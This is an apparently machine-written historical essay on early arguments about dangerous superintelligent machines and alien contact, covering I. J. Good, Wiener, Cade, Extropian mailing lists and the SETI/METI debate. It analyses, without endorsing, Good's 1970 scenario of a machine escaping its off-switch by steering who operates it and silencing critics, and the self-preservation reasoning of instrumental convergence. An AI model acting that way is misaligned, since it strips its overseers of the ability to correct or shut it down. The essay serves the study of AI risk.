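# Early arguments that alien or artificial minds could endanger humanity, and what later AI risk writing made of them

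## The terms, the people and the surviving records

From about 1960 to the early 2000s, a scattered group of statisticians, astronomers, roboticists, novelists and email-list subscribers argued over whether a mind far more capable than a human one would endanger humanity. Some had machines in mind and others alien civilisations. They had no such mind to study, so they argued from physics, economics and guesses about motive, and freely applied arguments about one case to the other. Much present-day writing on AI risk grew out of these exchanges, and some of it is by the same people.

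Two questions recur throughout the early arguments and the later AI risk writing: what would such a mind value, and would it need the matter, energy and space that people live on? An answer to one does not settle the other, though the two are easily confused. A mind might care nothing for humans but leave them alone because it has no use for Earth. It might also make their lives unbearable despite caring about them a great deal.

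### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Burden and colleagues point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this definition deliberately leaves open how anyone would build one. On the mailing lists, people wrote "SI", ">AI" or "Power" for the same idea.

*Singularity* has a messier history. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in the 1950s for a point at which technical progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, but it caught on only after 1993, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge tied it to the arrival of minds greater than human. People went on muddling it with other things, among them a curve of world population that shoots to infinity in 2029. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), complained about exactly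 that confusion and restated Vinge's sense: greater-than-human intelligence appears, and our predictions break down as a result. (Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the year before.)

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, "hard" if very fast and "soft" if gradual. Yudkowsky described the hard version in *Re: Singularity?*, an August 1999 reply to another subscriber, Eugene Leitl. Leitl had described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that people would have to cross. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no crossing, because if a self-improving program had the world's computers and a badly secured nanotechnology lab, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic. "Or at least that's the idea," he added. Speed matters because a hard takeoff would leave little time for laws or rivals to constrain the AI,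 or for people to change their minds.

*Moral convergence* is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the correct values. If this is true, a smarter alien or machine is a safer one. Bostrom's later "orthogonality thesis" contradicts this claim.

*SETI*, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, means listening, mostly with radio telescopes, for signals that nature would not produce. *METI*, messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, means transmitting signals on purpose. Unlike listening, transmitting reveals our existence and rough location to recipients of unknown character.

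### Before 1960

The worry about machines is much older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines*, in which he argued that people were creating their own successors. Each improvement gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to do for them what intellect had done for humans, until humans became the inferior race. His remedy was to destroy every machine. In Butler's argument, machines could gain supremacy without malice, simply by continuing to improve.

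Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, brought the word "robot" into English. Its robots become more powerful and intelligent, rebel, and kill every human but one. Most people still picture this story when they hear that AI might be dangerous.

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (July 1947) is the more interesting precursor. Its machines follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Since almost anything a person does carries some risk of harm, the machines interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. They don't rebel or compete with humans for resources. People suffer because the machines carry out an order that sounds benevolent but leaves out most of what people care about.

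Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, put all three works at the start of a timeline of early ideas about AI catastrophe that runs from 1863 to 1993. After Williamson, the entries move from fiction to computing. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann argued that there is a threshold of complexity below which an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself. Above it, an automaton can build more capable successors, which can then do the same. He called this process "explosive". Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and would at some stage take control. For 1966, Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade on a dilemma for governments. If a state restricts what its superhuman machine may know, it gets poor advice, but if it restricts nothing, it gives the machine control. Cade thought states would build the machines anyway, because any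 that refused would end up ruled by states that had built them.

Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled this history, so he had a stake in the subject, though his stated purpose was not self-flattering. He wanted to show that many people had developed the ideas over decades. When a reader asked why he was bothering, he answered that the history might reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He also said he had held a remote hope of finding a good idea he didn't already know, but had found none.

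Muehlhauser's timeline is very useful for dates and quotations, but he sorts old texts under much newer labels and leaves out people who doubted the warnings he collected. For example, he credits Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, about a program that spreads between computers and fakes its own death, with "convergent instrumental goals" and "the treacherous turn", which are Bostrom's terms from decades later. The plot fits these labels, but that doesn't show that Ryan was making the general argument rather than just writing a thriller. When a commenter objected to the absence of doubters, Muehlhauser asked for the name of anybody who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the exchange produced none. This doesn't mean that everyone agreed, since few people write rebuttals to an idea that hardly anyone has heard of. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* isn't an independent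 check on the period, because it repeats Muehlhauser's wording for several of the same entries.

### Who was arguing

The first group were computing pioneers: von Neumann and Turing, then the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, and later the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They wrote expecting their own field to succeed. The second group, the astronomers and physicists involved in SETI, had to ask what a civilisation thousands or millions of years older than ours would be like, and whether it would be wise to attract its attention.

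Transhumanists hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and the Extropians were the best organised of them in the 1990s. They wanted to increase "extropy", their name for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for growth. Their magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988 and their email list began in 1991. The Extropy Institute, led by the philosopher Max More, was behind both. A founder, evidently More, recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that the whole enterprise was the work of two graduate students with no money.

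In practice that meant longer lives, freezing the dead in the hope of revival, smarter brains, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and space settlement, as well as politics. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, asked how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government, and listed the abolition of income tax among the magazine's topics. David McFadzean (1996), who managed the list, posted its welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* for a member who had lost his copy. The message gives the creed as five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous Order is the free-market principle, the belief that order can arise from many people's separate choices without anyone directing them. Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, went back to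 some very old posts and found that an early version included "Cooperative Diversity" but not Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order.

These beliefs bear directly on the argument about dangerous minds. Someone who trusts spontaneous order can answer the fear of one all-powerful machine by saying that there will be many, which will trade with and restrain one another. Someone committed to Dynamic Optimism is not looking for reasons to stop. The list's rules reinforced these beliefs. In keeping with Extropian ideas, quarrels were settled under a private legal code, with a judge and an adjudicator for appeals. New subscribers got a reading list that included Moravec's *Mind Children* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, and a warning that the list was no place to debate the basics. The welcome message quoted Finney, who thought it a waste of everyone's time to come there and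 argue that governments are good for us or that death is desirable. So the archive is a poor sample of what educated people thought in the 1990s, but the fear of AI it contains is more interesting because it comes from people strongly inclined to be cheerful about technology.

The SL4 list, running by March 2000, was a smaller and stricter offshoot of the same milieu. Its name refers to level four, the Singularity, on Yudkowsky's "Shock Levels", a scale of how advanced a future a person can contemplate calmly. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky put galactic exploration at level two and complained that everyone used the scale for what fascinated them instead. Announcing the list's first online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with a moderator and a preference for advanced material.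 The SL4 site shared a server with the Extropy Institute but disclaimed any affiliation, though it acknowledged that many of the same people used both chat rooms.

The three groups knew of one another. The economist Robin Hanson organised an online debate on Vinge's idea, published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and invited Good, Minsky and Moravec. He also invited More, Finney, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as David Brin, Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, who had all written about extraterrestrial civilisations. The invitations show whose views Hanson thought relevant, though the people he invited did not necessarily contribute.

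### What survives of the lists

Mailing lists from this period are harder to date than books and journal papers. Muehlhauser wrote that hundreds of discussions on the Extropians list had introduced important new ideas, and that subscribers had agreed to keep everything from before 1998 private. But the archive he had collected contains posts from 1996 and 1997. When a reader who had just put up a mirror of the archive asked about the discrepancy, someone, evidently Muehlhauser, replied, "I probably got the year wrong."

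The index *Extropians By Subject* starts on 25 July 1996. Nine days later More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that the public archive was a couple of weeks old and that none existed for the Extropians list's first five years. So the private period ran from 1991 to July 1996. From then on, the welcome message told subscribers that they were writing in public.

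In *History/archive of list*, Tim Freeman (1996) explained that under the old rules nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission, so anyone publishing the archive would have to ask a great many people or be blamed by them. He saw some advantages to privacy, such as being able to speak freely without an employer finding out. He guessed that the list was private because someone had once tried to sell the archive on an early online information market, but the one knowledgeable person he asked had refused to tell him the reason. He concluded that anything of value from those years was "essentially lost".

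The early list's messages seem to have been unpublished rather than lost. In June 1999 another subscriber told Yudkowsky that the early list had been for paying members only and that nobody had archived it. Yudkowsky replied largely in capitals in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In the same thread, More told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of it himself and thought at least a couple of others did too. Finney had been rereading his own copies in 1996 and had talked of reposting some.

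The public copies still begin in 1996, but a few things from the private years have come out by other routes. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reports scans of all seventeen issues of *Extropy*, which preserve what the group's writers chose to polish for print. Scraps also turn up on neighbouring lists. For example, James Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on posting statistics to the Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography. Such statistics can show who was posting but not the content of their messages.

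Almost too many records survive from the later years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over some eight years, and 256,000 messages with the successor list, which starts in October 2003, included. A reader of that project estimated the gap between the older mirror and the successor list at about a year and a half, so a post from 2002 or 2003 that is missing from one copy may survive in another. The index ends in February 2036, so some of the time stamps are plainly wrong.

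The SL4 archive survives in a mirror, and its contents are uneven. In March 2000 a member forwarded a newspaper report of the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that new technologies could cause "something like extinction". Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, a company's chief executive, proposed "social automation" as the answer and gave a commercial voicemail assistant as his working example.

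All of this limits what anyone can say about who had an idea first. In *a double feature on the extropians*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok is surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk the Extropians had already covered in 1996. They had covered much of it, but the public archive only begins in July of that year. An argument that appears in its first weeks may have been new that summer, or it may have been commonplace among people who had been talking since 1991. Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993, so neither source covers the three years before the archive begins.

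A surviving post shows that someone had made an argument by a certain date, but not that nobody on the list had made it earlier, and it is even weaker evidence of who learned what from whom. Finney had been reading since August 1991, but Yudkowsky, who became the list's most influential writer on AI, admitted in 1999 that he had picked up the impression that the whole thing began in 1996. A few months later he asked, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, where he could find any account of the Institute's early days. Claims that an Extropian was the first to make an argument are best read as claims about the earliest surviving post. Such claims about Good are much better supported, because he published his warnings in print from 1959 onwards.

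## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1982

Good's first published warning appears on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. The lecture was about the perceptron, a simple learning machine made of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised. Most of the printed version covers nerve cells, random wiring and Rosenblatt's theorems, which Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn. Good then considers what would follow if somebody built a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million.

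Its owners could set it to design a better machine. Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. People would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

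Good expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near a "critical size" (a phrase von Neumann had used in 1949 for his threshold of complexity), so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore considered it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Good wanted the machines built, but this was an early argument for preferring a soft takeoff to a hard one. His guess for a really useful artificial brain was 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989.

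Good did not explain how anyone would give a machine the aim of serving human beings. Eleven months later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), showed why that might be the hard part. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want.

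The danger Wiener described requires only a fast machine and a badly stated goal. It can arise without an intelligence explosion or a machine cleverer than people, even if the machine obeys perfectly. This is a serious problem for Good's remedy, because "serve human beings" is the sort of instruction that the robots in Williamson's 1947 story carried out with horrible results.

### One oracle under the United Nations, 1962

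In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the steps in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make giant strides every month. An endnote traces the idea to a page in a statistical journal from 1951.

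Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one because it would not want to be replaced. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He saw selfishness here as an obstacle to progress and did not consider whether it was also a danger. But a selfish machine that grows by taking in new equipment closely resembles what later writers feared, because it has a reason to want resources that people are using.

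Good also thought that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, however, he expected the two machines to hold a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote playfully. But he gave no reason why machines built by rival governments would have compatible aims. And if the machines can decide for themselves to merge, it is hard to see how the United Nations would control the result.

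Cade, writing in 1966, expected the same rivalry to have the opposite outcome. He thought each state would hand policy to its machine because it feared rivals that had already done so. Building such a machine would take a major national effort, he argued, and no government would then leave it idle. If the West held back, countries "more accustomed to iron dictatorships" would go ahead. He expected the process to end with one supreme authority ruling the Earth. Muehlhauser quotes the passage at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity* but leaves the work out of his reference list, so the wording here comes from his transcription.

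In Cade's account, governments hand power to machines to keep up with one another, so his argument doesn't require the machines to seize power or have any ambitions. Its weak point is the step from information to control, since a government could let a machine see everything and still overrule it. Cade must also assume that leaders who overrule the machine will do so much worse that they lose power to those who obey it. That is plausible if the machine is far better at statecraft than any person, but much less so if it is only somewhat better, or if states can agree on limits and verify that everyone keeps to them.

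### The intelligence explosion, 1965

Good's best-known paper began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

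An article in Gizmodo calls this passage a "simple and elegant proof". It is certainly simple, but it isn't a proof, as becomes clear when the steps are set out:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore one better than itself.
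4. Its successors can do the same, with gains that stay large and keep coming quickly.
5. So machine intelligence soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". The philosopher David Chalmers later made a more careful version of this point, summarized in *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”*. He argued that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and that extending it will take them past the human level. Copying a human brain in software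 might be an exception, since people could make a perfect copy of a brain without learning how to make a better one.

The third step is stronger than it looks. The first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people could design, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. This fails only if the first machine is already about as good as machines can get. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvement will be large or quick. Good went straight from "better" to "explosion", which required the fourth claim, that designing minds gets little or no harder as minds improve.

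An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each redesign doubles a machine's ability, that a machine with twice the ability does design work twice as fast, and that the first redesign takes a year. The pace of later redesigns then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

| Work needed for each doubling | Time taken by the first four doublings | Ability after ten years |
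|---|---|---|
| The same as the last one | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | No limit: passes every level before the end of year two |
| Twice as much as the last one | 12 months each | About 1,000 times the starting level |
| Three times as much as the last one | 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months | 16 times the starting level |

In the top row, the waiting times never add up to more than two years, however many doublings there are. This is the explosion in its pure form. In reality, the need to make chips and run tests would interrupt it. In the middle row, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, so growth is steady. In the bottom row, difficulty grows faster than ability, so progress slows and the tenth doubling is finished only after 113 years. Yet the claim that each machine can design a better one is true in all three rows.

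Growth can also level off. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25%, and so on forever. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches five times the ability of the first.

Good had considered this possibility three years earlier, in the 1962 paper. He allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there wasn't one. If there was, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. In an endnote he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can be too large. His answer was that other things may limit human brains. A neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise, and a bigger head would make people top-heavy. These limits don't apply to a machine, so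 his answer is a fair reason to doubt that the ceiling sits at the human level. It gives no reason to think that the next improvement takes no more effort than the last. The jump from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton doesn't help much either, because it is a difference among people and is little guide to what lies beyond the cleverest of them.

An editor's note at the end of the 1962 paper raises another difficulty, which is that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the general point still holds. Research depends on more than ability, and some of the other things it requires don't speed up when the researcher gets cleverer.

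Good had no measurements to settle this, and nobody could observe how much AI speeds up AI research until the 2020s. His standard for "explosive" was fairly loose, however. Another 1962 endnote defined it as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and steady doubling every year would probably qualify. His conclusion that machines would leave people far behind could therefore hold even if returns diminished considerably. His conclusion that this would happen too quickly for people to adapt is much less secure, because it requires something closer to the top row.

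Good was wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. These errors count against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they aren't evidence about what would happen after it was built.

### What "docile" has to mean

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often quote the claim without the condition. To meet the condition, the machine must understand its own workings well enough to give the right advice, and it must be disposed to give that advice honestly. The intelligence explosion might produce the understanding, but Good's argument gives no reason to expect the honesty,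 and without it people would have no reason to trust the advice. If a machine is already docile enough to explain how to control it, people have mostly succeeded in controlling it.

Docility also doesn't solve Wiener's problem, because a docile machine will still carry out a badly chosen instruction. And the way Good expected people to build the machine made the condition harder to meet. He thought it would probably be a vast artificial neural network, fluent in ordinary language, which its instructors would train partly by reward and punishment, as one teaches a child. He saw it as an advantage that the network could learn, so that nobody would have to work out every detail of meaning in advance. He had also noted in 1962 that machines trained in this way were liable to make decisions whose logic their designers did not fully understand, but he did not connect the two points. If the designers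 can't follow the machine's reasons, they will find it difficult to tell whether they have taught it to serve people or only to behave well during training.

Good was less optimistic about the outcome than his opening sentence suggests. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make the human race redundant. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one when it became obsolete, questions that few people were asking in 1965.

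### Switching it off, 1970

The obvious reply is that people could turn the machine off. Turing raised this in 1951, in a passage that *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes. He imagined people keeping thinking machines under control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the human race would still find the experience humbling. He called this a new danger that could certainly give us anxiety. The harm in this passage is to human pride, and the switch may well work. Elsewhere that year he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not explain in either quotation how they would get past the switch.

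In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good explained how the machine could escape human control. Muehlhauser reproduces the main passage. The machine could recommend who should operate it and advise that they be well paid. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots, leaving no human at the switch. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians."

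Muehlhauser files this under the idea that a superintelligence will outsmart us, but what Good describes takes surprisingly little intelligence. Staffing decisions, generous salaries and mockery of critics are the ordinary methods of an ambitious official. The machine succeeds because people have become used to taking its advice, including advice about the people who are supposed to restrain it. (Vinge's argument in 1993 that confinement would fail depends much more on an enormous advantage in speed of thought.)

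Forbidding the machine to advise on its own staffing would help only against the crude version of Good's story, because a machine that advises on budgets, appointments and national policy can affect who holds the switch without ever mentioning the subject. A stronger objection is that Good never said why a machine, which has no evolved fear of death, would mind being switched off. The idea of instrumental convergence later filled this gap. A machine with almost any goal will usually fail to achieve it if it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. Good's 1970 argument explains how a machine could defeat the switch, but it needs either this idea or the assumption that the machine is selfish to explain why it would try.

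In the same paper, Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He thought that even if the machine was unlikely to be built soon, its repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

### A world with nobody in it

Good also asked in 1970 how bad it would be if the machines took over and people died out. He thought the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but would seem pointless because nobody would be there to be interested. If machines can't be conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", to which he assigned a utility of zero. He considered this preferable to the many human societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought the utility of those societies was negative.

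The reasoning depends on counting only experiences. Happiness adds to the total and suffering subtracts from it, so a world without any experience has a value of zero. On that view, the zombie world is better than a miserable society, but it is still worse than a tolerable one, so Good had given no reason to prefer it to a decent human future. He also compared only continuing states, which left out the deaths involved in human extinction. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty has value even if nobody experiences it would deny that a world without experience must have zero value.

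The premise about consciousness matters just as much, and Good was not committed to it. He had written in 1962 that machines could perhaps feel pleasure and pain. If they can, a world of machines might be very valuable or far worse than an empty one.

### Asking the machine about ethics, 1982

By 1982 Good had taken up a question he had passed over in 1959, whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy before they could design an adequate ethical machine. In three sentences that Muehlhauser quotes without naming the paper they come from, Good wrote that these problems were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years. He thought nobody could rule out producing an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them.

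Asking the machine for a theory of ethics is a circular way to make it ethical. People want the theory so that they can give the machine good aims, but they can rely on its answer only if its aims are already good enough to make it answer honestly and do no harm in the meantime. Checking the answer is difficult for the same reason. We learn little if the theory agrees with our own views, and when it disagrees, we can't easily tell whether the machine has seen further than we have or has gone wrong, because we would need the theory we asked for to judge. Even a correct answer might not change how the machine behaves, since it could know what is right without being motivated to do it.

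Moral convergence would break the circle, provided that the machine also acts on the values it comes to hold, because people could then safely build it first and ask it about ethics afterwards. Nothing in the three sentences shows that Good believed this, and his worry in 1970 about the machine's motives suggests that he didn't. A more modest solution is to start with a machine that only answers truthfully, rather than one with perfect values. People might be able to build that machine without having solved philosophy, but they would still have to make it honest without its help. Good had asked for the same thing in 1965 when he required the machine to be docile.

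## Whether contact with aliens could endanger Earth

Good worried about the motives of a machine that people would build. Astronomers searching for alien signals had to consider minds that nobody on Earth had made and that might have existed for millions of years. Such minds could endanger us in two ways. They might notice us and come here, or send a weapon. Or they might broadcast a message to everyone without ever learning that we exist, and we might ruin ourselves by following its instructions. Keeping quiet could help against hostile visitors, but it would not protect us from a message sent before humans existed.

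### The Arecibo message and Ryle's objection

On 16 November 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted a short coded picture towards M13, a star cluster roughly 25,000 light years away. The picture included the numbers one to ten, the structure of DNA and a human figure. No reply could arrive for about 50,000 years, so the transmission was more a demonstration than an attempt at conversation.

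Martin Ryle, a British radio astronomer who won a Nobel Prize in 1974, opposed sending messages to aliens because he feared they would attack. In November 1976 the New York Times reported his view under the headline "Astronomer Fears Hostile Attack; Would Keep Life on Earth a Secret". In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman place Ryle among several pessimists who all assume that aliens would probably be far more advanced than we are.

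There is a fairly good case that any civilisation we contact would be more powerful than ours. People have had radio for about a century, and the galaxy is around 13 billion years old. If civilisations typically used radio for only a century, two of them would almost never overlap. One that we do contact has therefore probably lasted much longer than ours, and would win any fight. Douglas Vakoch, a leading advocate of sending messages, accepts this. He and his critics disagree about what such a civilisation would want and whether it has already noticed us.

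### The dispute over sending messages

In the early 1990s, SETI researchers drafted two sets of rules. The first required astronomers who detected a signal to consult internationally before replying. The second covered messages sent when no signal had been detected. In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, the novelist David Brin recalls serving on the drafting committee. He writes that for more than ten years the second set also required discussion before sending, until enthusiasts for sending messages packed a series of meetings and removed the requirement. He and several colleagues resigned from SETI committees in protest.

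Vakoch, who was then at the SETI Institute, gave a milder account in the same exchange of essays. He wrote that a 45-member committee had voted three times against such a clause, partly because nobody had said what would count as consultation. If it meant approval by the United Nations, he doubted that the General Assembly would debate the matter before anyone had detected aliens. Both men took part in the dispute, so neither is neutral, but they agree that the requirement failed.

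Meanwhile, people kept transmitting messages into space. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a powerful planetary radar, and others sent rock music and an advertisement for Doritos.

Brin asks for silence only until there has been a long public discussion that includes historians and biologists as well as astronomers. He points to the moratorium that geneticists observed while they worked out safety rules. The astronomer Seth Shostak replied that such a discussion could only end in continued silence, because people who fear a lethal outcome will never find any level of risk acceptable. Nielsen (2013), in *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk*, raised the related worry that a whole galaxy might stagnate if every civilisation chose to hide out of caution.

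In his reply to Brin, Robin Hanson argued that we should wait before sending messages to aliens. A friendly civilisation can send us useful information, but it takes only one hostile civilisation to destroy us. Any answer will take decades at least, and perhaps millennia. If the aliens are far away, by the time they answer we will either be extinct or have learned most of what they could teach us. So we lose little by waiting while astronomy quickly improves.

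Hanson also argued that individual groups should not decide for themselves whether to send messages to aliens, and his argument hardly depends on what aliens are like. If a hundred groups own suitable transmitters and ninety-nine think sending is reckless, the hundredth can still send a message, and everyone bears the consequences. When any group is free to act, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if its judgement is the least accurate.

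Brin and Hanson both found the absence of alien signals ominous. If older civilisations are all keeping quiet, perhaps they know something that we don't. Zaitsev thought instead that other civilisations are timid and need coaxing. But the silence is weak evidence for either view, because we would also observe it if nobody were there, or if everyone were listening and waiting for someone else to begin.

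Vakoch takes that last possibility seriously and bases his case for sending messages mainly on it. He adds that older civilisations should be better than we are at deciphering strange messages, so mutual understanding may come sooner if they decipher ours than if we decipher theirs. Brin called this perhaps the first cogent argument for sending, but rejected it. He wrote that a powerful civilisation that wanted to talk could easily send an occasional "ping" to every planet with a promising atmosphere, and that we have received none.

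People who expect aliens to be kind often assume that civilisations come to share the same good values as they advance. Soviet doctrine held that any advanced civilisation would be altruistic and socialist, and according to Brin, Russian and European researchers later dropped the claim about socialism but kept the one about altruism. Hanson thought that most social scientists would find this implausible. He argued that people have become less violent over time partly because they have become more selective about whom they fight, and that they still take advantage of those who can't hit back. Aliens who treat their equals well could therefore still mistreat us.

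The anthropologist Jerome Barkow worried that a species that evolved in competition with another intelligent species might be automatically hostile to all intelligent strangers and regard peace with them as insane. It would search for extraterrestrial intelligence in order to find enemies. Nobody knows how often, if ever, evolution produces such a species, but the possibility shows that intelligence and cooperation within a species don't guarantee goodwill towards others.

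### Whether our radio leakage has already revealed us

People who defend sending messages to aliens usually argue that it's too late to hide. Radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century, and Vakoch argues that a civilisation only a few hundred years ahead of us could detect them. He extrapolates from the growth of radio telescopes since the 1930s. If that growth continued for another three centuries, our own instruments could pick up television leakage like Earth's from 500 light years away.

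Brin replies that detecting even our noisiest decade, the 1980s, would take a prodigious effort. The two claims are compatible, since another civilisation may find that effort routine. But Vakoch's figure of 500 light years needs a qualification. Television is less than a century old, so its signals will not reach a civilisation that far away for another four centuries or so.

An alien civilisation could already know that Earth has life without yet knowing that anyone here has built a transmitter. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for far longer than people have existed, and Nielsen expects any curious civilisation to pick out worlds like ours and then point its best antennas at them.

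In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk pressed Vakoch on the risk that a deliberate, concentrated signal could reach civilisations too distant or too modestly equipped to pick up Earth's radio leakage. Vakoch conceded that a powerful message might reveal us for the first time to someone a thousand light years away. He said that such stars didn't interest him much, because nobody wants to wait two thousand years for a reply. This is a reason to choose closer targets, but a beam aimed at a nearby star continues past it and could still reach more distant ones.

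The leakage argument is strongest for neighbours who are both close and very advanced, and much weaker for everyone else. Brin also asks why people are so eager to send a message if aliens can already detect us. Vakoch answers that the aliens know we are here but don't know that we want to talk. That is coherent, but it assumes that the aliens have found us, have not acted on it, and are waiting for an invitation.

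Some defenders of sending messages rely instead on distance. Nielsen reports that, in the physicist James Benford's summary of the debate, advocates said nobody could reach us because interstellar travel was impossible, while opponents said we were still hidden because our ordinary radio leakage was undetectable. Nielsen rejects both claims. He thinks a sufficiently advanced civilisation could detect the leakage and travel between stars, but probably wouldn't gain both abilities at the same time, so it might know about us long before it could reach us.

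The loudest signals from Earth come from the radar that astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets, not from television or greetings. Hanson noted that, by one of Zaitsev's measures, these accidental signals had reached about a million times more possible listeners than the deliberate ones. Others had used such comparisons to excuse sending messages, but Hanson concluded that we should ask whether the radar is worth the risk.

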